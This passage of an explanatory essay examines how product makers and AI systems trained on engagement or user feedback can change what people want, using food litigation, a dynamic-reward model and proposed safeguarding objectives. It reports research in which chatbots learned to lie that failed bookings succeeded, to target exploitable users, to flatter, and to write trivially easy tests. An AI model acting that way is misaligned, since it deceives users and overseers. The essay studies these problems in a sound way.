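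A company can profit from a change in buyers' tastes without having intended it. Elster similarly argued that rulers benefit when poor people resign themselves to having little, but that people can become resigned without their rulers' help. To show intent, a critic needs documents or testimony about what the company knew and decided.

### What a court found about cigarettes

The US government accused the largest cigarette companies of decades of fraud. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found after a trial that the companies had designed cigarettes to control how much nicotine smokers received and to deliver enough to create and sustain addiction. She found that they did this by adjusting features such as the tobacco blend, filter and additives, while publicly denying that they manipulated nicotine. An appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009.

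The judge made these findings of fact after both sides had presented evidence. They cover intent and concealment as well as design. The case also involved one identifiable drug, whereas researchers still disagree about whether food can be addictive.

### The Martinez suit

Bryce Martinez learned at 16 that he had type 2 diabetes and fatty liver disease. He sued 11 companies, including Kraft Heinz, Coca-Cola and Mars, alleging that they had used the tobacco industry's techniques to make addictive ultra-processed foods and market them to children. Mia Roberts Perez, a federal judge in Philadelphia, dismissed the suit in August 2025.

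A judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit at this stage assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would support a legal case. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether the companies did what Martinez alleged. Perez (2025) explained in *Martinez v. Kraft Heinz Company, Inc., et al* that only nine of the complaint's 668 paragraphs were about Martinez himself. He had listed more than 100 brands without identifying which products he ate, how much, or when. One brand, Gerber, had at least 246 products. Perez added that she was "deeply concerned" about how companies create and market these foods, but she made no finding about that either.

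Martinez's lawyers then proposed a 437-page complaint that named 179 products he had eaten between 2009 and 2021. Perez rejected this version too, on June 30, 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's advisory *Attempt to Amend in the First UPF Personal Injury Suit Fails* (2026), she applied the "but-for" test and found he had not plausibly alleged that he would have avoided his illnesses if he had never eaten a given product, or anything from a given company. The rise in childhood diabetes as these foods spread was not enough, because it was only a correlation.

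The test is hard to meet. If Martinez had eaten equal amounts of all 179 products, each would have made up about 0.6% of the total, and removing any one would probably have changed nothing, even if together they had made him ill. The same is true of a cracker that supplies 5% of a buyer's sodium. Its maker can truthfully deny having given the buyer a general taste for salt, and so can the makers of everything else the buyer eats.

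Courts sometimes avoid this problem by holding a group of companies liable together. Perez refused to, because Pennsylvania law requires the companies' products to be identical in the way that makes them harmful, and Martinez's complaint described different additives in different foods. Agneshwar and Wiesner (2026) report in *UPF Litigation Update* that she said Martinez may have plausibly alleged that these foods, or some of their ingredients, can raise the risk of certain diseases. But he had not linked particular products to his own illness.

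National Law Review's *First Major Ultra-Processed Food Case Ends in Dismissal* (2026) declared the case over on July 20, 2026. Three days later, O'Brien (2026), in *Lawyers seek revival of failed UPF lawsuit against Big Food*, reported that Martinez's lawyers would appeal. The appeal goes to the Third Circuit, the regional federal appeals court. Agneshwar and Wiesner, who defend companies in product liability cases, think plaintiffs in suits like this probably can't link products to one person's illness. Other courts have yet to decide. In July, Arnold & Porter counted seven other personal injury suits. The plaintiff in one of them, in Florida, has since narrowed the claim to a single disease and about 80 products.

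### San Francisco's suit

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued on behalf of the people of California, so he did not need to explain any one person's illness. The suit accuses ten companies of unfair and deceptive marketing and of creating a public nuisance (San Francisco City Attorney, 2025). The city wants a court to stop the deceptive marketing, impose civil penalties and make the companies help pay for the harm. Greenberg Traurig's *Ultra-Processed Food Manufacturers Face New Litigation Challenges in California and Beyond* compares the approach to earlier suits over lead paint. The food industry replies that companies following federal safety and labeling rules should not be liable for a nuisance.

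The city's main allegation about design is that after tobacco companies bought food makers, they used what they knew about addictive cigarettes to develop addictive foods, and that rivals copied them. The purchases are documented. Gearhardt (2026), in *Like Meta, We Should Be Suing Ultra-Processed Food Companies*, cites research by Laura Schmidt showing that some flavor additives used in cigarettes also went into children's sweetened drinks. This is evidence that the companies shared flavor technology, but it doesn't show that the drinks were addictive, since a flavoring can make a cigarette pleasant without causing dependence.

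San Francisco also alleges that the industry knew of the harm by April 8, 1999, when a Kraft vice president warned the heads of large food companies about their products' effects on public health. Moss described the same meeting in his 2013 article, so there is independent support for the claim that it took place. A warning about obesity and its costs would show that executives knew of a health problem, but not that they knew their recipes were changing what people wanted.

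Neither plaintiff has asked a court to treat a change of taste as an injury in itself. Martinez sought compensation for disease, and the city alleges deception and costs to the public. A company that openly sold a harmless snack and gave its customers a lasting preference for it would face little risk of liability under either theory.

The companies moved San Francisco's case to federal court, arguing that the city was the real plaintiff. PepsiCo's lawyer said that the city and county would receive any civil penalties (California Courts Newsroom, *California suit over ultraprocessed foods sent back to state court*, 2026). Judge Jon Tigar returned the case to state court on April 23, 2026, holding that the real plaintiff was the state, which cannot sue or be sued in federal court on the ground the companies had used (Foley Mansfield, *Litigation Targeting Ultra-Processed Foods*).

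By July, the state court had not set a schedule for the companies' attempts to have the case dismissed. In the latest reported ruling, in August, a judge refused to make the companies pay the city's costs of getting the case back to state court (O'Brien, 2026, *Judge denies San Francisco's $83K request in UPF suit*). No court has decided whether the conduct the city alleges would break the law, or heard evidence on whether the allegations are true.

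## AI systems scored on preferences they change

Recommender systems and chatbots go through much the same loop as the cracker, but faster, since a recommender can change what it shows someone after every click. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes how companies train these systems to maximize clicks, likes, shares and viewing time, which the companies treat as evidence of what people want. The systems' output then influences what people do, and that behavior becomes new training data.

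| In the product loop | In a recommender or chatbot |
|---|---|
| Recipe | A rule for choosing what to show, or a version of the chatbot |
| Stated liking | A thumbs-up or a heart |
| First purchase | A click |
| Repeat purchase | Coming back the next day or week |
| Volume per buyer | Viewing time or messages sent |
| Trial in shops | An A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen users |
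| Taste stock | Anything in the person that affects how they respond, including beliefs and moods |

Companies can use these signals to pick the best of a few finished versions, as in an A/B test, or to train the system directly. In training, a chatbot writes replies, a program scores them, and the chatbot is adjusted to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. This can repeat for thousands of steps, so a flaw in the signal has many more chances to affect the result than in a single A/B test.

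OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, treats return visits much as the cracker company's managers treat repeat purchases. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company says it cares less about clicks and time spent than about whether people did what they came to do. But it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to." People might also return out of habit, or because the chatbot has changed what they want.

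### A model of a person who can change

Most methods for training AI assume that a person judges outcomes by one fixed standard. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption in their dynamic-reward model, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

- the possible situations outside the person, s, such as which videos they have already seen
- the person's possible cognitive states, θ, which cover everything that affects their judgment, including preferences, beliefs and emotions
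- the actions the AI can take, a
- a transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of each next situation and cognitive state
- a scoring rule for each cognitive state, R_θ(s, a, s′), which gives the score a person in that state would assign to a step

The AI can influence the person because its action, a, is part of the transition rule. The model also allows a person in one cognitive state to judge what happens to them in another, so they can object now to treatment they would later welcome.

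In the researchers' main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. He scores each action as follows:

| | By his original standard | By his changed standard |
|---|---|---|
| The AI shows conspiracy content | −100 | +100 |
| The AI does nothing | +10 | −100 |

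Bob's original standard implies that the AI should never show him the content, even if he somehow became a conspiracy theorist, while his changed standard implies that it always should. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best by every standard the person could come to have. A change of standard does not always make a case ambiguous. If the content only made Bob mind it less, doing nothing would still be best by both standards.

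An AI designer has to choose which standard counts. One option is the running score, which judges each step by the standard Bob has at that moment. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one +100, so over H steps the totals are:

always show = −100 + 100(H − 1)

never show = 10H

Never showing the content scores 20 over two steps, compared with 0 for always showing it. Over three steps, always showing it scores 100, compared with 30 for never showing it, and the gap grows with each further step. As with the two crackers, the option that changes the person scores higher only if the optimizer counts enough future steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize total engagement come close to using this objective, because each click reflects what the person wants when they click.

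Chatbot ratings can create the incentive even sooner, because people usually rate a reply after reading it. If Bob rates a single exposure after it has changed him, he gives it +100, compared with +10 for doing nothing. So even a chatbot that considers only one reply at a time would score higher by changing him.

### Scoring by the original standard

An AI that judges everything by the standard Bob starts with will leave him alone if he starts out disliking conspiracy content. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the company measures his preferences, the AI will keep showing him the content. If he loses interest for some other reason, the AI will try to change him back, because every step without the content scores −100 by his starting standard. Measuring his preferences again may not help, since the AI will have kept them the same in the meantime.

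Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on what a user, Charlie, wants at the start. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot encourages them, although he might otherwise have come to question them.

Scoring an AI on a person's initial preferences can also lead it to change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI scored on his original ambition pushes him into poetry, which changes what he wants. It then keeps him there, even though he now scores each step at −10, because its own score ignores that change.

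### The same scores in a different story

We cannot determine from the model which of Bob's standards deserves more weight. Carroll and colleagues show this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once it has, she feels energized and is glad of the nudges, including those she will get when she is tired again. Her scores and transitions are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a rule that uses only these numbers must treat them the same way.

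Lowering the original Bob's score doesn't rescue the running score, because the changed Bob may adjust his score too. A defender might argue that if becoming a conspiracy theorist is really so bad for Bob, his original self should score it much lower than −100. Over ten steps, he would have to score the first exposure below −800 to make never showing the content the better policy. But if the changed Bob then raised his +100 to +200, the original Bob would need to go below −1,700, and neither has a natural place to stop. The running score also assumes that we can add up scores given by different versions of a person, which philosophers dispute.

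Someone whose standard seems to have changed may only have discovered what they already preferred. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer a person's preferences while that person is still learning them, like the woman who has tried only a few olives. In the dynamic-reward model, both a discovery and a change of taste can appear as a new θ.

Other recent papers accept that AI will change people and consider how much change to allow. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that chatbots should adapt to each user and that bounds on personalization can keep manipulation and lock-in manageable. She wants systems to keep learning from users' behavior while separating stable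 preferences from noise. That distinction would not protect Bob, because a preference the AI had created could also be stable.

Carroll and colleagues say an objective contains an influence incentive if every policy that maximizes it makes the person's standards develop differently than if the AI had done nothing. Under this definition, the influence can be an unintended side effect. Bob's example proves that a reasonable-looking objective can contain such an incentive. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained systems act on it, and whether real people change and stay changed.

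### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In each round the chatbot talked to the users, another AI model produced their ratings, and training made well-rated replies more likely. The chatbot behaved well in almost all cases at first, but harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme.

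In one setting, users asked the chatbot to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. Users rated the chatbot badly when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs, and it learned to encourage them. When the researchers made only 2% of the therapy users easy to exploit this way, the chatbot learned to recognize those users from their background details and mostly gave the others appropriate advice.

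Much of this was pandering rather than influence. The therapy users already wanted to do the harmful thing, and each conversation contained only one reply, so the chatbot could not gain by changing what they wanted later. Two results come closer to Bob's case. After a failed booking, the chatbot sometimes tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, the chatbot learned to leave out the risks, because users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings.

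The researchers concede that this last setup was unrealistic, and they designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior. The experiment is strong evidence that training can produce manipulative strategies when feedback rewards them, but we can't use it to estimate how often real users' feedback does.

### Training on real users' hearts

Meta has tested this kind of training on the public. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions that people leave on only about 0.1% of replies from the company's chatbot. They trained a program on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart, then trained the chatbot partly to raise that prediction. They compared three versions of the chatbot in a live test, with at least a million prompts for each.

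| Weight on hearts in training | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The smaller increase is less certain, with a p-value of 0.034. The calculation also treats every prompt as independent, although the company assigned whole users to each version and one user can send many prompts.

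The chatbot became more cheerful and also learned to say goodbye. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one in the training data. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply before the user had finished. As with Mondelēz's cookies full of baking soda, the goodbyes obviously raised the system's score without improving the product.

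Han and colleagues show that a company can train a chatbot to get more approval from real people. They did not measure whether the chatbot changed what those people wanted, and users' existing liking for cheerfulness could explain the whole increase. The gains were largest in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where a lasting influence on users would matter a lot.

The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. When hearts' share of a new user's first-day feedback measure was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. But people who liked the chatbot from the start would leave more hearts and come back more often.

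### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to please and agree with users.

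The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. But the model scored well on standard evaluations, and users in A/B tests seemed to like it, so OpenAI released the update.

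Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give more detail on those tests, based on interviews with employees. The company had narrowed many candidates to a handful, and the winner was a version known internally as HH. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The company's most vocal users complained as soon as it launched. OpenAI went back to the March version, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates, including the March one, had been too sycophantic.

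OpenAI's first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That is only part of the explanation, because HH also did better on daily return. A company that ignored thumbs-up ratings and counted only return visits might have chosen it too. Return visits still mattered to OpenAI that October, when the head of ChatGPT told employees that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

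### Does feedback cause the flattery?

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) doubt that training on preferences is the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. The models first learn to predict text, then to imitate good answers to instructions, and then to favor the kinds of reply people prefer. Three tests measured whether a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, or protected the user's self-image.

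In all nine combinations of model and test, the sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92% of the score after it. Preference training raised the score in only four combinations, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest single rise after instruction training came from OLMo 3's final training stage, which rewards answers a program can check. OLMo 3 echoed users' opinions 79.6% of the time before preference training, 81.8% after it, and 93.5% after the final stage.

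*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an earlier study found sycophancy in models trained only to predict text, but that the result did not hold for OpenAI's models of that kind.

Given these findings, we can't assume that user feedback is to blame whenever a chatbot flatters people, but they don't rule it out as a cause in GPT-4o. The open models learned from fixed collections of preferred and rejected replies, whereas OpenAI added ratings from its own users and gave them too much weight. The models Yang and colleagues tested were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It seems likely that chatbots pick up much of their sycophancy early and that giving users' approval heavy weight can make it worse.

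Even that would not show that a system had learned to change what people want. HH could have won its A/B test by giving users praise they already enjoyed.

### Do people change and stay changed?

The evidence for lasting changes in users' preferences is much thinner. In a joint study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, OpenAI analyzed surveys of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers had suspected the chatbot's humanlike voice would affect people, but it made no difference. The people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The MIT Media Lab describes its findings on heavy use as correlations, and lonely or distressed people may simply use chatbots more. Even if heavy use did make people lonelier, that wouldn't show that it changed what they want.

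A stronger design randomly assigns people to different chatbots. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) did this with 2,028 British adults. The researchers adjusted one model to create five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and encouraged a relationship. Each person talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. As the title indicates, the effects depended on how strongly the chatbot encouraged a relationship and how long people were exposed to it. Because assignment was random, needier people could not choose the warmer versions. To show that a change in preference lasted, researchers would also have to measure the preference well after the conversations ended.

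Some users became attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, perhaps 100,000 people, according to Fortune (2026). Some of them protested that the newer model was cold by comparison. But these users had stayed with GPT-4o after most others had moved on. As with loyal margarine buyers, it is unclear whether using the product created the attachment.

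Field trials of recommender systems and similar services show that people's behavior can keep changing for months. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) collects several examples:

- YouTube made its home-page recommendations more varied for over four months. More users watched at least one video a day, and the effect grew over time.
- The music service Pandora changed how many ads people heard. Effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.
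- Google changed the number of ads on mobile phones and found that the effects on users were still increasing after many weeks.

A company that ended these trials after two months would have underestimated the effects. But people who respond more and more to ads may be learning what to expect from the service while still wanting the same things from it.

Users' behavior can also change permanently because the recommender has changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomized trial of a temporary campaign to promote social good on an online platform. The campaign made the platform more engaging, and the effect continued after the campaign ended. The researchers attribute this mainly to the recommender. The campaign led users to engage with different content, and the recommender learned from that and kept showing them a different mix.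 Shifts in the categories of content that users saw support this explanation over persuasion or novelty.

A recommender adapts to its users while their preferences change, so a lasting rise in use could come from better predictions, changed preferences, or both. Better predictions can't explain a lasting rise in sales of a cracker, because the cracker stays the same while buyers get used to it. To separate the two effects in a recommender, a company could give people who had used different versions the same unpersonalized feed and check whether they still chose differently some months later.

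### Users who steer the system

Bob only reacts to what he sees, but real users may know that their clicks affect what they get next and click accordingly. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks when this strategy works. In his model, a user decides rationally whether to start on an item, but impulse determines how long she continues. The algorithm tries to maximize the time she spends.

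One of his examples is someone who wants calm music while working but is easily drawn in by a favorite singer. Suppose she listens for 20 minutes each time she accepts the singer's songs and 10 minutes each time she accepts calm music. If she accepts every recommendation, the service gets more listening time by recommending the singer. To make calm music the better choice for the service, she has to accept the singer's songs less than half the time, because half of 20 minutes is 10.

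She gives up some enjoyment each time she refuses the singer, whom she likes a little even at work. Suppose a session with the singer is worth 2 to her, a session with calm music is worth 3, and the service needs four refusals to learn what she wants. She loses 8 in total by refusing, then gains 1 from each later session, so steering the service leaves her better off only if she looks more than eight sessions beyond the refusals. Shirali proves that each type of user has such a critical horizon. Users who look further ahead than this can steer the algorithm, and the rest are steered toward the algorithm's own objective. The horizon also depends on other users, because someone with unusual tastes has to do more to stand out.

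A "not for me" button could make steering much easier. If the listener could play the singer's songs but press the button, losing 0.5 each time, she would lose only 2 over four presses and recover that in two sessions. She must lose something with each press so that people who really do want the singer have a reason not to press the button.

Shirali cites some evidence that users act strategically toward recommender systems, from work by Haupt and colleagues and by Cen and colleagues. Some people who noticed a chatbot flattering them had also stopped confiding in it and used it only for practical tasks, according to comments analyzed in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026). Such comments can't show how common this is, and people who don't notice the flattery wouldn't write them.

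Because users can act strategically, there is good reason to doubt that an algorithm can push everyone in any direction. But Shirali assumes that a user's interests stay fixed during a session, so his result applies to people who know what they want and have trouble getting it. Bob could use the controls to refuse the first conspiracy video while he still scores it at −100, but once he has watched it, he would use them to ask for more.

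## Objectives that do not reward changing the buyer

A designer who wants to protect someone like Bob, or a cracker buyer, needs an objective under which changing people earns nothing.

The two cracker recipes can be used to test an objective. Over four periods, the intense recipe sells 26.375 packs per household and the plain one sells 24. But buyers who kept the taste everyone had at the start would choose 5 packs of the intense recipe or 6 of the plain one in every period, for totals of 20 and 24. An objective that protects these buyers should therefore rank the plain recipe higher. This test treats the number of packs a buyer would choose as the buyer's score for a recipe, which is generous to sales data but keeps the arithmetic simple.

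### Looking less far ahead

The easiest remedy is to count fewer periods. A company that counts only one or two periods picks the plain crackers. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why a short horizon can help. An optimizer can't learn a strategy that takes longer than its horizon, and a strategy it can learn may not make up for its early losses before the horizon ends. The second reason applies to the crackers.

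A short horizon can also hide the harm done by influence. A misleading headline, for example, gets a click but loses the reader's trust. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Chatbots have a similar problem, since developers usually train them on ratings of single conversations. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* found that relationship-seeking AI seems most appealing over that period. A short horizon also doesn't help once tastes have changed, as in the example where the supplier failure left a short-sighted company with the intense recipe.

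An AI that ignored the future entirely would be of limited use. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the optimizer short-sighted and let an overseer supply the foresight:

score = immediate reward + overseer's estimate of the action's future value

The overseer must make the estimate without seeing how the action turns out, so training does not reward the AI for long plans that only the results would justify. In one experiment, an AI wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write trivially easy tests. The version trained with an overseer's estimate got a lower measured score but did much better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

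A cracker company could add a reviewer's estimate to first-period sales in the same way, but the outcome would then depend on the reviewer. One who disliked changing people's tastes might subtract 2 packs from the intense recipe's 5. Another who considered the change healthy brand loyalty might add 2, and the intense recipe would win by 7 to 6. If reviewers began to base their estimates on how earlier launches had sold, the incentive to change tastes could return. Farquhar and colleagues found that gaming over several steps can reappear when approval depends on outcomes. Their method also doesn't stop an AI from flattering people in a single reply, and it gives up good strategies that the overseer can't understand. They advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

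### The taste people started with

Scoring by customers' original taste gives the protective answer, 24 packs to 20, however many periods the company counts. But the company's sales records don't include the 20. They show the 26.375 packs that customers bought as their taste changed, so the company would have to estimate how many they would have bought if it hadn't.

It also has to decide which moment counts as the start. Suppose it first measures tastes when customers are fully used to the intense recipe. Each period, they would then choose 8 packs of the intense recipe or 2 of the plain one, so the intense recipe wins by 32 packs to 8 over four periods. The result is reward lock-in, as with Bob.

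### People who never had the product

The company could instead judge the recipes by the tastes of people who have never eaten the intense cracker. Those tastes can change over time, so this standard doesn't tie anyone to an old taste. Suppose snacks from other companies raise these people's taste stock from 0 to 0.1, 0.2 and then 0.3 over the four periods. They would choose 21.8 packs of the intense recipe and 21.6 of the plain one, so the intense recipe does slightly better.

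That seems fair to the company, which did not cause the change. But if every snack maker used its rivals' customers as the baseline, tastes across the market could shift a lot while each company concluded that it had not caused the shift.

Suitable unexposed people may also be hard to find. Someone who has never bought a popular cracker may dislike crackers, so a company would do better to delay the launch in randomly chosen towns. Researchers have used random assignment to study chatbots' influence. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes experiments in which people who shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. They chose immediately afterward, so the effect might have been brief. The researchers therefore ran a month-long study with OpenAI in which they assigned people to discuss personal matters, impersonal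 matters or anything they liked. Comparing these groups can show whether the topic matters, but all of them used the chatbot, so none can serve as an unexposed group.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, build this kind of comparison into the objective itself. They call something "delicate" if it is hard to put a value on and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. A path-specific objective credits an action with all its effects except those that work by changing the delicate thing. For the crackers, the score would be:

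score = S(r, h̄₁) + S(r, h̄₂) + S(r, h̄₃) + S(r, h̄₄)

Here S(r, h) is again the sales of recipe r at taste stock h, and h̄ is the taste stock buyers would have had anyway. A designer can hold h̄ at its present value, assume a rule for how it changes, or simulate it under a trusted policy. If h̄ stays at 0, the intense recipe scores 20.

The objective still lets an optimizer respond to changes it did not seek. In one of the paper's examples, an agent could reach an ice cream sooner by pushing someone off a path into a river. Under a path-specific objective, the agent takes the long way around, but it uses the path if the person has already fallen in. Likewise, if an accident left the taste stock at 0.5, a company would freeze it there and keep the intense recipe.

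The researchers tested three versions of the idea in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service. All three slowed the change in readers' interests with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some change, because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive to change something is enough only if that thing rarely changes for the worse by accident. A company can shift buyers' taste for crackers without trying, so that taste does not meet the condition.

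### Penalties and limits

Another approach is to measure the change in preferences and penalize it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues first trained a model on simulated users' past choices to predict how their preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then trained recommenders on the sum of three scores, based on the preferences users had at each moment, their starting preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

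| Recommender | By current preferences | By starting preferences | By random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is more than the slight reduction the paper describes. The high sum is weak evidence of success, because the researchers trained the penalized recommender to raise it. A recommender trained only on the model's predictions scored 15.52 with the simulated users, which is more encouraging. But the researchers designed those users so that manipulating them would increase engagement, and the method has not yet been shown to predict changes in real people.

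If people who never had the intense cracker keep their original taste, the same three scores add up to 72 for the plain cracker and 66.375 for the intense one. A weaker penalty may fail over a longer time. If only the running score and the starting standard count, with equal weight, the plain cracker scores higher over four periods (48 to 46.375), but the intense one scores higher over ten (124 to 120).

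A fixed limit would prevent large sales gains from outweighing the penalty. *Constructive Alignment* proposes one called bounded influence. It first defines how far a person's preferences have departed from a baseline at time t:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

θₜ is the person's preferences at time t, and E is their expected value. π is the policy under review, π₀ is the baseline policy, and d is a measure of distance. The policy is acceptable only if it meets two conditions:

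Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

B is a budget for total influence through time T, and δ is a cap at each step. With the plain recipe as the baseline, four periods of the intense one produce departures of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. These add up to 2.125, so a budget of 2 would rule the plan out. As written, the cap limits how far preferences can be from the baseline at any time, although the paper presents it as a limit on the speed of change. A limit on speed would have to apply to the difference between one step and the next.

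The baseline is harder to choose than the budget. Suppose customers are already used to the intense recipe, and the baseline is to keep selling it. Going back to the plain recipe produces the same departures, 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so the budget that would have ruled out introducing the intense recipe now rules out dropping it. *Constructive Alignment* suggests minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. It concedes that a baseline of no intervention works poorly when people's existing preferences involve harm, as in addiction. A cracker company could choose no crackers at all, its own old recipe or whatever its rivals sell as its baseline, and the formula gives no reason to prefer any of them.

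### Requiring every self to agree

The 2024 paper on the dynamic-reward model proposes a rule that permits a policy to influence a person only if it does at least as well as inaction by every standard the person could come to have. The full version, ParetoUD, chooses a policy that passes this test and that no other passing policy beats by one standard without doing worse by another.

Buyers' original taste favors the plain cracker by 24 to 20, while the taste of someone fully used to the intense recipe favors the intense one by 32 to 8. Because the two tastes favor different recipes, the company has to keep the plain cracker if that is what inaction means. It could still make the cracker crisper if buyers with both tastes would like that.

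ParetoUD is one of eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. The table shows them applied to the crackers, on the assumption that tastes would stay at 0 if the company kept the plain recipe.

| Objective | Standard that counts | Intense vs. plain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running score | The one held at each step | 26.375 to 24 | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| Final score | The one held at the end | 31.25 to 24 | Ignores earlier objections completely |
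| Initial score | The one held at the start | 20 to 24 | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural-shift score | The one people would have developed anyway | 20 to 24 | Can't count improvements on that course |
| Constrained running score | The one held at each step, provided preferences develop as they would have anyway | Intense barred | May allow little except inaction |
| One-step score | The present one, for the next step only | 5 to 6 | Can still reward influence, and limits what the AI can do |
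| Privileged score | One that the designer considers correct | Depends on the choice | Someone has to make that choice |
| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have | Intense barred | Often allows only inaction |

Each of the eight objectives either permitted undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. This was true even if the designer knew everyone's possible preferences and how they change, so better measurement alone would not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

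### A salt cut that people come to welcome

The same numbers can apply to a change that many people would want to allow. Suppose a bakery is considering replacing its salty loaf with a less salty one, and h now measures how used its customers are to less salt. They buy 5 + 3h of the new loaf or 6 − 4h of the old one. After some months with the new loaf, they prefer it, are glad the bakery made the change, and have lower blood pressure.

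The new loaf fails every protective rule. It loses 6 to 5 over one period, and 24 to 20 when scored by customers' original taste or by the taste of people who have never tried it. Four periods of it exceed an influence budget of 2, and it fails ParetoUD because it scores lower by the original taste. It wins on the running and final scores, but the intense cracker won by the same amounts, so, as with Bob and Diana, the two cases can't be told apart from the numbers alone.

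Small steps can get around the veto. If customers can't taste a 5% cut in salt, they have no reason to rate the bread lower, and the bakery can treat the new recipe as the starting point for the next cut. Nine such steps remove 37% of the salt. Bakers in the Tunisian city of Bizerte gradually cut the salt they added to bread by an average of 35% over three years without customers noticing, according to *A Successful Pilot Experiment of Salt Reduction in Tunisian Bread*. But a snack company could raise the salt in its crackers the same way.

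### Asking people which changes they want

Buyers themselves could tell the two cases apart, because a bread buyer may want to get used to less salt, while a cracker buyer may not want a stronger taste for it. Suppose the bread buyer counts a full unit of change in taste as a gain of 2 packs per period, and the cracker buyer counts it as a loss of 2. The change adds up to 2.125 units over the four periods, or 4.25 packs. Including it raises the new loaf's running score to 30.625 and lowers the intense cracker's to 22.125, which is less than the plain cracker's 24.

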